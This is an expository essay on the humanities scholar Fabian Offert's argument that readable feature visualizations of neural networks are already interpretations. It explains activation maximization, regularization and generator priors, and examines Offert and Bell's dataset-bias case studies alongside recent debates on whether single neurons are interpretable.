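# Fabian Offert on feature visualization and the interpretation of neural networks

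## Who Offert is and how a feature visualization is made

Fabian Offert is a digital humanities scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who writes about the images computer scientists make to explain neural networks. His central claim is that these images need interpretation themselves, because engineers have to intervene in the technique to make its images readable, and the more readable an image is, the less it shows of how the network processes its input. He therefore considers the opacity of neural networks a question for the humanities.

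These pictures are mostly feature visualizations, which are images that strongly activate a chosen part of a neural network and so indicate what that part responds to. Offert's argument depends on the details of how they are made.

### Career and main texts

Offert came to artificial intelligence from the arts. In the Diffractions Collective's interview *Latent Deep Space*, he recalled studying performance art and, for one music theatre piece, helping to build a life-sized copper circuit on stage that the musicians opened and closed by walking across it. He says such work led to his view that a critic of AI needs a tangible relation to the systems. He then worked at German cultural institutions, including the ZKM, a center for art and media in Karlsruhe, where he was assistant curator. In 2020 a biography by the Berlin media art festival transmediale listed him as a doctoral candidate in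 Media Arts and Technology at Santa Barbara, with a dissertation on neural networks as image-making machines. He was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, in a German research program called "The Digital Image", before he joined the Santa Barbara faculty.

Offert is now associate professor for the history and theory of the digital humanities at UC Santa Barbara. His profile there also lists him as director of the university's Center for the Humanities and Machine Learning, but the center's team page lists him as co-director with Rita Raley, a professor of English.

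Offert makes his case in five main texts. He first set it out in a workshop paper, *"I know it when I see it"* (2017), and extended it to art history in "Images of Image Machines" (2018). The fullest version is "Perceptual Bias and Technical Metapictures", an article with the art historian Peter Bell, published online in 2020 and in print in 2021. *Maschineninterpretation mit Interpretationsmaschinen* (2023), roughly "interpreting machines with interpreting machines", is a German project report. The latest text is *Vector Media*, a book with Leonardo Impett on how machine learning models represent culture, which the University of Cambridge dates to 28 April 2026.

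### Image classifiers and why they are hard to understand

Most of the networks in these texts are convolutional image classifiers, which take in a picture and return a label from a fixed list, such as "fence" or "bell pepper". The network receives the picture as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for the colors, and passes them through a stack of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the layer below by a set of weights and adds up the products. In most networks, it then replaces a negative sum with zero. The result, which the neuron passes on, is its activation for that picture.

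Many of the layers do this by convolution, which gives the network its name. A small grid of weights, called a kernel, slides across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so a kernel that detects vertical edges can detect them anywhere in the picture. A kernel's responses together form a channel. The last layer has one neuron for each label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest activation.

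The program sets the network's weights during training. It runs a labelled picture through the network, measures how far the answer is from the correct label, and works backwards through the layers to find which small change to each weight would reduce the error. It makes those changes and repeats the process with more pictures, often for many thousands of rounds. The pictures usually come from ImageNet, a collection of over fourteen million labelled images gathered from the web. Most training uses only the part chosen for a 2012 competition, about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. CaffeNet, an eight-layer network used often in the early visualization work, was trained on that part and so has 1,000 output neurons. By 2016 researchers had a rough understanding of what the layers of such networks do. As Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) summarize it in *Synthesizing the preferred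 inputs for neurons in neural networks*, neurons near the input respond to corners and textures, and those in the middle respond to things like faces and chairs.

Anyone with access to a trained network can print out every weight in it, but the printout explains almost nothing. Offert bases his account of why on *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018), an article on law and machine learning that distinguishes two sources of opacity. The first is inscrutability, which the definition quoted in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools* (Strandburg, 2019) describes as a case where the rules behind a decision are too complex and numerous, among other things, for a person to follow. The second is non-intuitiveness, where a person can follow the rule but cannot see why it should hold.

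A rule can be counterintuitive without being inscrutable. For example, a lender's model might turn down everyone who fills in the form in capital letters. That rule is simple enough to state in one line, but few people would expect capital letters to have anything to do with repaying a loan. Selbst and Barocas complain that explanation techniques deal almost entirely with inscrutability. Once people know a rule, they fall back on intuition to judge whether it is a good one. Selbst and Barocas find this unsatisfying because much of the value of machine learning lies in finding relationships that defy intuition. The same distinction applies to images, which can represent a great many weights in a form a person can take in at a glance, but don't make the network's reasons any more intuitive.

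### Activation maximization, step by step

An obvious way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the neuron most. The results are often ambiguous. If the top photograph shows a bird on a branch, the neuron may be responding to the bird or to the branch, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. The collection may also lack the most informative picture.

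Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed computing the picture instead. They called the method activation maximization, and in its basic form it goes like this:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run it forward through the trained network as far as the chosen neuron, and read off the activation.
3. Work out for each pixel whether the activation would rise or fall if the pixel became slightly brighter, and by how much. These numbers together are the gradient.
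4. Change all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Go back to step 2 with the altered image, and stop when the activation no longer rises much or after a set number of rounds.

Feature visualization uses the same optimization method as training, except that it takes the gradient with respect to the image's pixels instead of the network's weights, as Evans (2019) explains in *Sensory Optimization*. The network itself does not change. A researcher can maximize the activation of a single neuron, a whole channel or a whole layer (which produces the DeepDream pictures), or the output for a class.

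Write *x* for the image and *a(x)* for the activation it causes. The plain version of the method is then

maximize *a(x)* over all images *x*

and each round adds to *x* a small multiple of the gradient of *a*. Erhan and colleagues had one restriction even here: after every step they rescaled the image to the average overall intensity of the training examples, measured as the length of the list of pixel values. They worked with small networks, trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on patches of natural images of 12 by 12, and they were surprised at how well it went. From nine different noise images the procedure mostly arrived at roughly the same pattern, and even in the third layer the patterns looked interpretable.

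The method worked much worse on large photo classifiers. When Nguyen and colleagues maximize CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output without any constraint, they get an image that the network classifies as a bell pepper but that looks like colored static to a person. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report the same problem in *Feature Visualization*, the article that did most to make the technique presentable. Carefully tuning the step size did not help. Long runs brought out some of what the neuron actually detects, but under a layer of high-frequency patterns, which change sharply from one pixel to the next.

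The cause of the patterns is only partly understood. Olah and colleagues suspect the operations that shrink the image by skipping positions or pooling neighboring values, because these create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They also see a close relation to adversarial examples, which are images that a network labels confidently but incorrectly by human standards. In a standard example, a network labels a photograph of a school bus "ostrich" after changes too small for people to notice.

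### Making the image readable

Researchers responded by constraining the search. The regularized version of the method is

maximize *a(x)* − *λR(x)* over all images *x*

where *R(x)* measures some unwanted property of the image, and the number *λ*, which the researcher chooses, sets how heavily that property counts. A common choice for *R* is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels and so penalizes noise. Other constraints work without an explicit penalty. Some programs blur the image slightly in every round. Others shift, rotate or rescale it at random before each step, a trick known as jitter in the case of shifts, so that only patterns which survive small movements can build up.

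The results are recognizable but odd. Images made this way for "bell pepper" tend to show several separate pieces of shiny green skin and no whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the network never learned the shape of a pepper or whether the procedure causes the problem, since adding another piece of skin is an easy way to raise the activation when every pixel changes separately. Olah and colleagues note that penalties on noise also suppress legitimate edges, because edges, like noise, are high-frequency patterns.

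A toy example, made up for this text, shows what a penalty does. An image has four pixels in a row, each either +1 (white) or −1 (black), and a neuron's activation is the sum of the pixels weighted by (1, −0.2, 1, −0.2). The plain method gives each pixel the sign of its weight. This produces the alternating image (1, −1, 1, −1), which has the highest possible activation, 1 + 0.2 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.4. The penalty subtracts 0.25 times the sum of the squared differences between neighboring pixels. The alternating image has three jumps of size 2, so the sum is 12 and the penalty is 3.

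| Image | Activation | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2.4 | 3.0 | −0.6 |
| (1, 1, 1, −1) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

The uniform white image now has the best score of all sixteen possible images. It activates the neuron less than the alternating image, 1.6 against 2.4, and its second and fourth pixels are white even though white there lowers the activation. Someone who saw only this image would have no reason to think that the neuron has two negative weights. With a *λ* of 0.04 instead of 0.25, the alternating image would still have scored best for the same neuron, so what the picture shows depends partly on *λ*, which is not a property of the network.

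Real networks are more complex than a weighted sum of four pixels, so one has to measure how much a constraint reduces activation.

The third version gives up on adjusting pixels directly. Nguyen and colleagues added a second network in 2016, a generator *G*, which turns a short list of numbers *z*, the code, into an image *G(z)*. Its makers had trained it to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations in one of CaffeNet's late layers, 4,096 numbers per picture, and to make the results hard to tell from real photographs. The search then runs over codes:

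maximize *a(G(z))* over all codes *z*

The gradient passes from the neuron back to the image, then through the generator to the code. Both networks stay fixed and only the code changes. The researchers also added a light penalty on large codes and cut off extreme values, which improved the images considerably.

The resulting images look almost like photographs. Each shows a single object, such as a candle or a lawn mower, with plausible colors and often in a plausible setting. The search can only reach images that the generator can produce, so static is almost impossible. This is the strong form of a natural image prior. The variety is limited, though, and the researchers chose their settings for image quality. They also report no correlation between how strongly a neuron fires and how recognizable its image is. In the toy example, the readable image also had the lower activation, but this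 result suggests that a clearer image need not mean a lower activation, at least among images from a generator.

It is harder to tell the two networks' contributions apart. Olah and colleagues warn that with a learned prior it may be unclear what came from the model under study and what came from the prior. Nguyen and colleagues have some evidence that their images reflect the model under study. Their generator was trained only on ImageNet, which consists mainly of pictures of objects, yet it produced clear scenes for a network trained to distinguish 205 kinds of places. But that network had nearly the same architecture as CaffeNet. With GoogLeNet and ResNet, the images got worse the more the architecture differed from CaffeNet's. The researchers mention another possible reason, that gradients propagate poorly through very deep networks. If the mismatch in architecture is to blame, a sharp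 image partly reflects how well the generator suits the network, and a blurred one need not mean that the neuron has learned anything less definite.

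## Why Offert says a readable image has already been interpreted

The engineers treat it as a practical nuisance when a prior leaves visible traces in the picture, but Offert thinks this is inherent in visualization. He developed the argument between 2017 and 2020, and some parts of it are much stronger than others.

### 2017: two pre-interpretations and the non-concept

The 2017 paper takes its title, "I know it when I see it", from a US Supreme Court justice's remark about obscenity. The phrase stands for the common idea that people understand something once they can see it. Nobody can see a model's internal states until someone makes them visible. Offert argues that this takes two technical operations, dimensionality reduction and regularization, and that both are already interpretations of the model, made before anyone views the result. He calls them pre-interpretations.

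Researchers use dimensionality reduction to draw maps of their data. A model represents each input as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and people can picture only three. Software therefore reduces the points to two or three dimensions, which distorts some of the distances between them. Feature visualization doesn't involve this reduction, because activation maximization searches among images at the network's full input size. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Regularization is the pre-interpretation that matters here, and the four-pixel example showed how a penalty can change the winning image.

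Offert's deeper worry is that a model's internal states may have no human equivalent. He explains this with word embeddings, models that place words in a vector space so that words with similar uses lie close together. Such a model can answer the question "what is to woman what king is to man?" The program takes the numbers for "king", subtracts those for "man", adds those for "woman" and looks for words near the result. In a made-up two-dimensional example, "king" is at (5, 1), "man" at (1, 1) and "woman" at (1, 4), so the result is (5, 4). If "queen" is at (4.5, 4.2) and "princess" at (3.8, 4.5), the program lists "queen" first, then "princess", but no word sits at (5, 4) itself. Offert calls such a point a non-concept. It has no equivalent in the real world, and people can describe it only in terms of what it is not. He holds that the internal states of machine learning models are non-concepts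 in general.

That "only" is too strong, because people can describe things they have no word for. Most shades of paint had no name until a manufacturer invented one, yet anybody could have said that a certain shade lay between green and blue, closer to blue. The word-analogy example also fits poorly with Offert's case for the first pre-interpretation. There he cites the finding that distances tend to lose their meaning in high-dimensional spaces, but word analogies work because the distances still mean something.

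He has better evidence from image networks. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that the images that activate a single neuron are no more meaningful than those that activate an arbitrary combination of neurons. They suggested that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual neurons. If so, a picture of one neuron shows only an arbitrary part of that space.

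Where people need an intuitive view of a model, Offert recommends showing many images rather than presenting one as the representation of an internal state. He admits that this is not a general solution. The advice is good even for someone who rejects non-concepts, since describing a neuron that responds to several kinds of picture takes several pictures.

### 2018: the image as a sample

In "Images of Image Machines", Offert tried to make the word "interpretation" more exact by borrowing an idea from Johanna Drucker, a scholar of visual culture and the digital humanities. A work of art allows many interpretations, some more likely than others, and Drucker describes interpreting it as collapsing this probability distribution into one outcome. Offert claims that this metaphor is literally true of feature visualizations. He writes that each image is a sample from the probability distribution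 that the whole model approximates, so people who interpret the image are interpreting an interpretation.

Taken literally, the claim is wrong. A classifier estimates how probable each label is for a given image, not how probable the image is, so it supplies no distribution over images to sample from. Activation maximization doesn't draw samples either. A sampler returns images in proportion to their probability, whereas the optimization moves from its starting point toward a nearby maximum of the activation. The version with a generator comes closer, because random codes give samples from the generator's distribution, but it still searches for the code with the highest activation.

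A weaker claim still holds, and it is enough for Offert's purpose without any probability theory. The procedure has many possible results, because different starting noise can lead to a different peak and a different penalty can move the peaks. Whoever publishes one image has therefore selected it, knowingly or not, and viewers interpret something that the procedure and its operator have already chosen. How much the results vary has to be tested by experiment. Erhan and colleagues saw little variation in their small networks, but for larger ones some researchers have deliberately increased it, because one neuron may respond to several different things.

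### 2020: perceptual bias

In the article with Bell, Offert places the argument within a wider dispute about biased machines. Offert and Bell write that critics of machine vision concentrate on dataset bias and hope to fix it with more diverse pictures. Offert and Bell add a kind of bias that more pictures would not fix. Every learning system has to make assumptions to handle new data, and researchers call these assumptions inductive biases. The sliding kernels of a convolutional network, for example, build in the assumption that a pattern matters in the same way wherever it occurs. Offert and Bell use "perceptual topology" for the set of inductive biases that determines how a system can represent the visual world. They use "perceptual bias" for the difference between how people reasonably expect the system to see and its actual perceptual topology. Perceptual bias therefore depends partly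 on the observer and would shrink if people expected less of the system.

In its syntactic form, the bias concerns how the image looks. Unconstrained maximization produces static in which a person sees neither structure nor content, although it may be the image that activates the neuron most. Offert and Bell connect this static with texture bias, the tendency of common convolutional networks to rely on surface texture. Regularization remedies the static by adding biases that suit human eyes.

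Texture bias is an awkward example of something that lies in the system and not in the data. Offert and Bell cite a 2019 study by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who found that a network trained on ImageNet tends to label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. But when the researchers trained the same architecture on ImageNet pictures with scrambled textures, it relied much more on shape, so at least this part of the perceptual topology depends on the dataset.

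In the semantic form of the bias, people expect an object to be spatially coherent. According to Offert and Bell, different neurons in a convolutional network respond to different aspects of an object, and the network reuses those neurons to detect other objects. They stress that this makes recognizing whole objects possible rather than hindering it. A faithful picture of one neuron would therefore show a mixture, and regularized images often show what Olah and colleagues called "strange mixtures of ideas". The remedy here is a natural image prior, but Offert and Bell think it also removes the non-human way of representing things that the image was supposed to show.

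### Does a clearer image show less?

Offert and Bell's main thesis, which they derive from the two remedies, is that a feature visualization's representational capacity is inversely proportional to its legibility. Images that show "something" are further from the network's perceptual topology than images that show only noise.

They measured neither quantity, so "proportional" is a figure of speech. One version of the thesis is true by logic alone. If faithfulness means high activation, a search restricted to some images cannot have a higher maximum than a search among all of them. But this doesn't show that restricting the search makes the result more legible. Allowing only upside-down photographs would lower the maximum without making the result easier to read, and Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between activation and recognizability among their generated images.

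More importantly, how faithful the image is depends on which inputs it is meant to describe. Suppose that in the four-pixel example all real photographs have matching neighboring pixels. The neuron's only inputs from photographs are then uniform white, which gives an activation of 1.6, and uniform black, which gives −1.6. On photographs it is a brightness detector, and the white image produced with the penalty describes it well. The alternating image shows the signs of all four weights correctly but never occurs in a photograph. Offert and Bell's thesis is plausible for the network's response to every possible grid of pixels, but the image produced with the penalty can be more faithful to what the neuron does with photographs.

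Offert and Bell could reply that the patterns in the static matter for photographs too. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, suggest that visualizations of standard vision models may be hard to read because these models rely on features that people cannot make sense of. If the network uses such features in everyday classification, a filter that removes them removes evidence. This is the best support for the thesis, but it depends on how much of the static consists of such features and how much is an artifact of the gradient.

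Treating the unconstrained image as the faithful one is also a problem. Oikarinen and Weng found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind its lower activations are often very different. An image that maximizes a neuron's activation, whether noisy or clear, leaves most of this out.

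Robust networks are a more direct counterexample. Adversarial training slightly alters each training picture in whatever way most misleads the network, which must still learn the correct label. Maximizing a neuron's activation in such a network tends to give a recognizable image even without strong constraints. For this reason, Wong and colleagues print visualizations from adversarially trained models in the main part of their paper and move those from standard models to the appendix. The clarity comes from the network, not from a filter on the picture. Although their robust ImageNet classifier is less accurate than the standard one (61.23 percent versus 74.03 percent), legibility and faithfulness can evidently increase together when the network itself changes.

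Offert and Bell knew of attempts to change the inductive biases of networks, and they give three reasons for leaving them out of scope. Companies have little incentive, apart from marketing, to build resistance to bias into their models, so most detection will happen after the models are built. Thousands of models with the old perceptual topologies were already in use. And controlling inductive biases in machine vision was still an open problem. These are good reasons for a critic who has to examine existing models, but they can't support the general statement that Offert and Bell go on to make about human and machine vision.

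### Nagel's bat and Mitchell's metapictures

Offert and Bell write that the difference between the human and the machine perspective is "irreconcilable" and appeal to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1974 that a person could know every physical fact about a bat and still not know what it is like to be one. They infer that no translation of a network's perceptual topology into human terms can be complete.

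The comparison doesn't support so strong a claim. Nagel's argument is about conscious beings, and Offert and Bell do not argue that an image classifier has experiences. If it has none, someone who knew its weights and activations and understood what they do might not be missing anything. This is difficult because there are millions of weights and activations. Robust networks also suggest that the gap between human and machine vision depends on training, which would be odd if the two were irreconcilable.

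The term "technical metapicture" is easier to defend. Offert and Bell adapt it from the image theorist W. J. T. Mitchell, who describes metapictures as "pictures about pictures". His examples include Velázquez's *Las Meninas*, in which a painter at work looks out at the viewer, and the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. The duck-rabbit illustrates a theory of vision, but it also makes viewers notice their own seeing. Mitchell also thought that a metapicture could sum up a whole theory of knowledge, but only when somebody looks at it.

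Offert and Bell change Mitchell's idea of the metapicture in two ways. Mitchell's metapictures are primarily about pictures, while theirs are about seeing, specifically machine seeing. Theirs are also interpreted twice, first by engineers, who have to add outside information such as a natural image prior to produce something interpretable, and then by the viewer. Offert and Bell therefore want people to treat a feature visualization as an illustration, not as a trace of the network in the way a photograph is a trace of what was in front of the camera.

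This recommendation rests only on the fact that the picture depends on choices that are not properties of the network, and doesn't require the inverse law or the bat. Offert and Bell pass over one difference from Mitchell's examples. Anybody can see the trick in a duck-rabbit, but a photorealistic candle from a generator looks like a candle, with no visible sign of the prior used to make it. It becomes a metapicture for a viewer who knows how it was made. Offert and Bell do print their own settings in a note, down to the size of the jitter.

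### Do single neurons match concepts after all?

Offert's account of entangled concepts was close to the standard view among engineers when he and Bell wrote. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Their leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

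Nick Cammarata, who helped make this case while at OpenAI, now thinks it was a mistake. His October 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons are understandable and that weak tools and flawed architectures made them look tangled. The Chinese trade-press report *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) describes how his team re-examined the cat-and-car neuron. They tuned the regularization to keep the search close to the activations that real images produce, and they also looked for what suppresses the neuron. V shapes excite it, whether in a fox's face, a flame or the jets of a fireboat, and round shapes suppress it. Whiskers and fur appeared in the older visualizations because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs.

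This is good evidence for one half of Offert's position and against the other. The neuron looked like a mixture of cats and cars under one set of constraints and a V detector under another, which is what he means by a technique that interprets. But if Cammarata is right, the more carefully constrained images represented the neuron better, when under the inverse law they should have represented it worse. The supposed non-concept also had a short, positive description.

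Cammarata and his colleagues had once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. With an improved architecture of the same size, trained on the same data, he counts 99 to 100 percent as easily interpretable. In the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits suggest that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, another 7 percent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as "one thing".

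Other researchers were less impressed. According to a Newsroom America report (2026) summarizing MIT Technology Review's coverage, Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models.

More systematic work followed in November, all of it on language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026) wrote *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* in a fellowship program at Anthropic. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and John the evangelist, the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but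 in both cases the neuron contributes "John" to the output. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss, or prediction error, by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated, though some were polysemantic. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9 percent limit on added loss to 23 open models. The share of neurons a model needs for each token, roughly a word or part of one, falls as models grow, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in the Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons rises about twentyfold, so there is more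 to read even if each neuron is readable.

None of the language-model results transfers directly to convolutional image classifiers. Cammarata's vision results do concern such networks, but the 99 percent figure comes from an improved InceptionV1, and Cammarata says the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it. Offert and Bell used a successor, InceptionV3, which would need its own test. They had also written that disentangling a network generally takes heavy supervision or artificial inductive biases, and a change of architecture is arguably a change of inductive bias. But the engineers made the changes to InceptionV1 to help deep layers learn, and readable neurons were a side effect.

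The new findings are also consistent with concepts involving many neurons, which is most of what Offert and Bell claimed. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented things related to the fact, so a distributed representation isn't necessarily unreadable or deeply non-human.

A feature may still be invisible in pictures of single neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applies sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the original InceptionV1. These auxiliary networks re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, and they split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. Cammarata distrusts such tools, and 高 reports that Cammarata found the extracted features respond more broadly than the neurons themselves. But Gorton also found additional curve detectors that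 fill gaps in the known set and are not apparent from any individual neuron, so visualizing neurons one at a time would have missed them.

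## What the images showed about datasets, and how far they can be trusted

Offert continued to work with feature visualizations despite his doubts about them. In "Images of Image Machines" he proposed that art historians study them next to the paintings, and two years later he and Bell used them to look for bias in ImageNet. Several of the images pointed to something in the training pictures, but it is much less certain that they showed what the classifier relied on.

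### Adding visualizations to the collection

People usually demand interpretability from models that affect somebody's life, for example by setting a credit rating. Offert also wanted it for models that sort paintings, where mistakes do little damage and a low error rate might seem enough. He wanted art historians to be able to include the machine in their analysis instead of just accepting its results.

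In Offert's procedure, the historian trains a classifier on a collection, uses it to generate a large set of visualizations, and interprets these together with the paintings and the model's output. An odd detail in a visualization is a reason to go back to the paintings. Offert calls this a Verfremdungseffekt, Bertolt Brecht's word for making something familiar look strange so that the audience thinks about it. He wants to use the strangeness, which engineers try to remove by adding constraints.

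The art historian Emily Spratt wrote in *Dream Formulations and Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that DeepDream's images had no "direct interest to art historians in a conventional sense". But she wanted art historians to help build training sets and interpret visualizations, and she saw that the technique could expose training errors. Her example comes from Google engineers, whose visualizations of dumbbells had an arm attached because so many of the training photographs showed a weightlifter holding the dumbbell.

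Spratt also found traces of the training data without using synthetic images. She ran artworks from the Metropolitan Museum through a program that labels and captions pictures. It labelled El Greco's *Christ Healing the Blind* a carousel and captioned a photograph of Georgia O'Keeffe clutching her collar as showing a man holding a cell phone.

### Faces, drapery and the color blue

Offert tested his proposal on a small example. He took an InceptionV3 network already trained on ImageNet and trained it for ten more epochs, or passes through the data, on paintings from the Web Gallery of Art. He used 1,400 images for each of three classes: portrait, landscape and still life. The classifier reached 95 percent accuracy on its validation images. He then visualized the "portrait" and "landscape" outputs with very little regularization, only a slight smoothing of the image every four rounds.

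In the "portrait" image, Offert saw faces and, to his surprise, drapery. He looked up the training picture with the highest score, Moretto da Brescia's *Christ with an Angel* (1550), and found two faces and three prominent pieces of drapery. He took this as confirmation of what he had seen and suspected a historical or geographical bias in the collection.

One painting that contains both features can't show which of them raised the score, or how common drapery is in the other portraits. Even without bias, the network could have learned to use folds of cloth as a clue, because it only had to tell portraits from landscapes and still lifes, and nearly every sitter in almost any collection of portraits wears clothes.

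Offert and Bell later made a stronger claim in *Towards Open Computer Vision Methods*, a 2020 conference abstract. They reported a heavy emphasis on drapery where one would expect faces to matter most, and connected it with texture bias. A direct test would cover the faces in some portraits and the clothing in others, and compare how far the scores fall.

The "landscape" image had a blue shift, which Offert read as aerial perspective, the painter's habit of making distant things bluer. But he normalized the three color channels of the finished image independently, which can itself shift the colors. Normalizing usually means stretching each channel to fill the range from 0 to 255. Suppose the red values in an image run from 100 to 200 and the blue values only from 100 to 110. A pixel with red 120 and blue 108 is slightly more red than blue. After stretching, its red value is 51 and its blue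 value 204, so it looks strongly blue.

Stretching preserves the order of values within a channel, so an increase in blue toward the horizon could still be real. But the overall amount of blue in such an image is weak evidence about the network. Offert also normalized the image after the optimization, so it isn't quite the image the optimization produced. He doesn't report checking the result against the landscape paintings.

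A larger study of a different collection makes both readings more plausible. Gonthier, Gousseau and Ladjal (2020), in *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks*, fine-tuned InceptionV1 on 80,000 images in 25 artistic styles. They visualized channels in the middle of the network and retrieved the 100 paintings that most activated each one. One channel had become a detector for red and blue drapery and another for blue mountains. The retrieved paintings matched, with figures in blue dresses, such as Mary, for the first channel and blue mountains for the second.

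The same study found that two training runs with identical settings sometimes produced very different detectors. In the visualizations of one channel, Gonthier and colleagues could recognize houses after some runs, flowers after another and more abstract patterns after others. A feature in a visualization may therefore be the result of chance in one training run, and Offert's example used one network. Visualizations can also fail to show what a channel responds to. One channel close to the output responded mostly to Japanese ukiyo-e prints, but nothing in its visualization indicated this.

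### People behind fences and landscapes in sunglasses

ImageNet was a more important target because developers often train a network on it and then adapt the network to another task, and the adapted network may keep ImageNet's biases. For their 2020 article, Offert and Bell visualized output neurons of an InceptionV3 network trained on ImageNet and hand-selected images that showed something non-intuitive about the dataset. Their cases therefore show that the method can produce surprising findings, but not how often it does or how many of those findings are false.

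In the image for "fence" they saw the mesh of a fence and also people confined behind it. They went through the 1,300 training images of the class, whose full name is "chain link fence", and found such scenes. The conference abstract puts their share at 1 to 5 percent (13 to 65 images), depending on what counts as "behind". Someone who looked at 20 images drawn at random would have a 36 to 82 percent chance of seeing no such scene, so the visualization was useful as a hint about where to look.

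Offert and Bell also conclude that people behind a fence make the classifier score a picture as more fence-like. Counting images can't establish this, because any picture of a person behind a fence also contains a fence, which could account for the whole score. To show that the person matters, someone would have to remove the person, leave the fence, and find that the score drops. Offert and Bell did not report trying this. Viewers might also be reading the human shapes into the mesh.

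They then ran one picture from the class through Google's reverse image search. Although a person dominated the picture, Google returned the Wikipedia entry for chain-link fencing. Offert and Bell call a connection between Google's algorithm and ImageNet "unverifiable but likely". It is unverifiable, but "likely" goes too far, since any decent image search might recognize a chain-link fence. They also mention that a text search for "chain-link fencing" brought up no people behind fences, which is some evidence that the association between people and fences had not spread to Google. The argument also rests on a single picture, and Offert later criticized arguing from single examples.

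The "sunglass" case is better, because looking at the data corrected the interpretation. In the visualization, Offert and Bell saw sunglasses merged with body parts, and what looked like desert landscapes mirrored in the lenses. The training images are full of close-ups in which the lenses reflect the surroundings or the photographer, a popular kind of stock photo. The reflections in the visualization therefore matched the training images, but the desert, which they call a "chimera", came from the viewers.

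They blame the narrow choice of photographs for what the network learned. Another possible cause is that the 2012 version of ImageNet has a separate class called "sunglasses". A network that has to distinguish two nearly identical classes may learn any small difference between them, including how the photographs are framed.

### The opposite of pornography

The third case is an experiment by Gabriel Goh. In 2016 Yahoo published open_nsfw, a classifier that scores pictures from 0 to 1 for how likely they are to be pornographic ("not safe for work"). In his blog post *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw* (2016), Goh used the generator method of Nguyen and colleagues to produce images with extreme scores. The highest-scoring images were obviously pornographic. The lowest-scoring ones showed hills, streams and pleasant scenery, which Goh thought was probably an artifact of the harmless pictures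 in the training set.

Offert used this in 2017 to illustrate the non-concept. He argued that people define non-pornography only by what it is not, but Yahoo's model had apparently replaced that negative definition with a positive one, the pastoral landscape. A particular idea of what is safe had gone into the model, and users couldn't examine it because they had no access to the training data.

The arithmetic of the classifier explains why the images have any positive content. The score depends on two output neurons, one for unsafe pictures with activation *n* and one for safe pictures with activation *s*:

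score = *e*ⁿ / (*e*ⁿ + *e*ˢ)

If a picture left both *s* and *n* at zero, the score would be 0.5. To get down to 0.018, *s* has to exceed *n* by 4. A search for the lowest score therefore favors pictures that raise *s*, and Goh found that hills and brooks do so. Most classifiers with a "safe" output would have some picture that strongly raises it, whether or not anyone had decided what safety looks like.

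It is unclear why the image the network scores as safest is a landscape. The documentation for Yahoo's *open nsfw* confirms that the company trained the model with safe pictures as negative examples and that editors labelled the images, but Yahoo did not release them. The negatives may have included many landscapes, as Goh guessed. But Yahoo had first trained the network on ImageNet, so its landscape detectors may have come from that training. Goh's generator, trained on an unrelated set of photographs, may also have limited which images could appear. Of the images it can produce, a country scene may just look least like skin.

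Offert's more general point doesn't depend on the answer. Yahoo warned users that the definition of unsafe material is subjective, and the definition of "safe" is subjective too, because somebody had to choose the negative examples.

### Can people predict a network from its visualizations?

All three cases depend on somebody drawing the right conclusion about the network from an image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues measured how well people do this with convolutional neural networks (CNNs) in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They cite both Offert's 2017 paper and his article with Bell.

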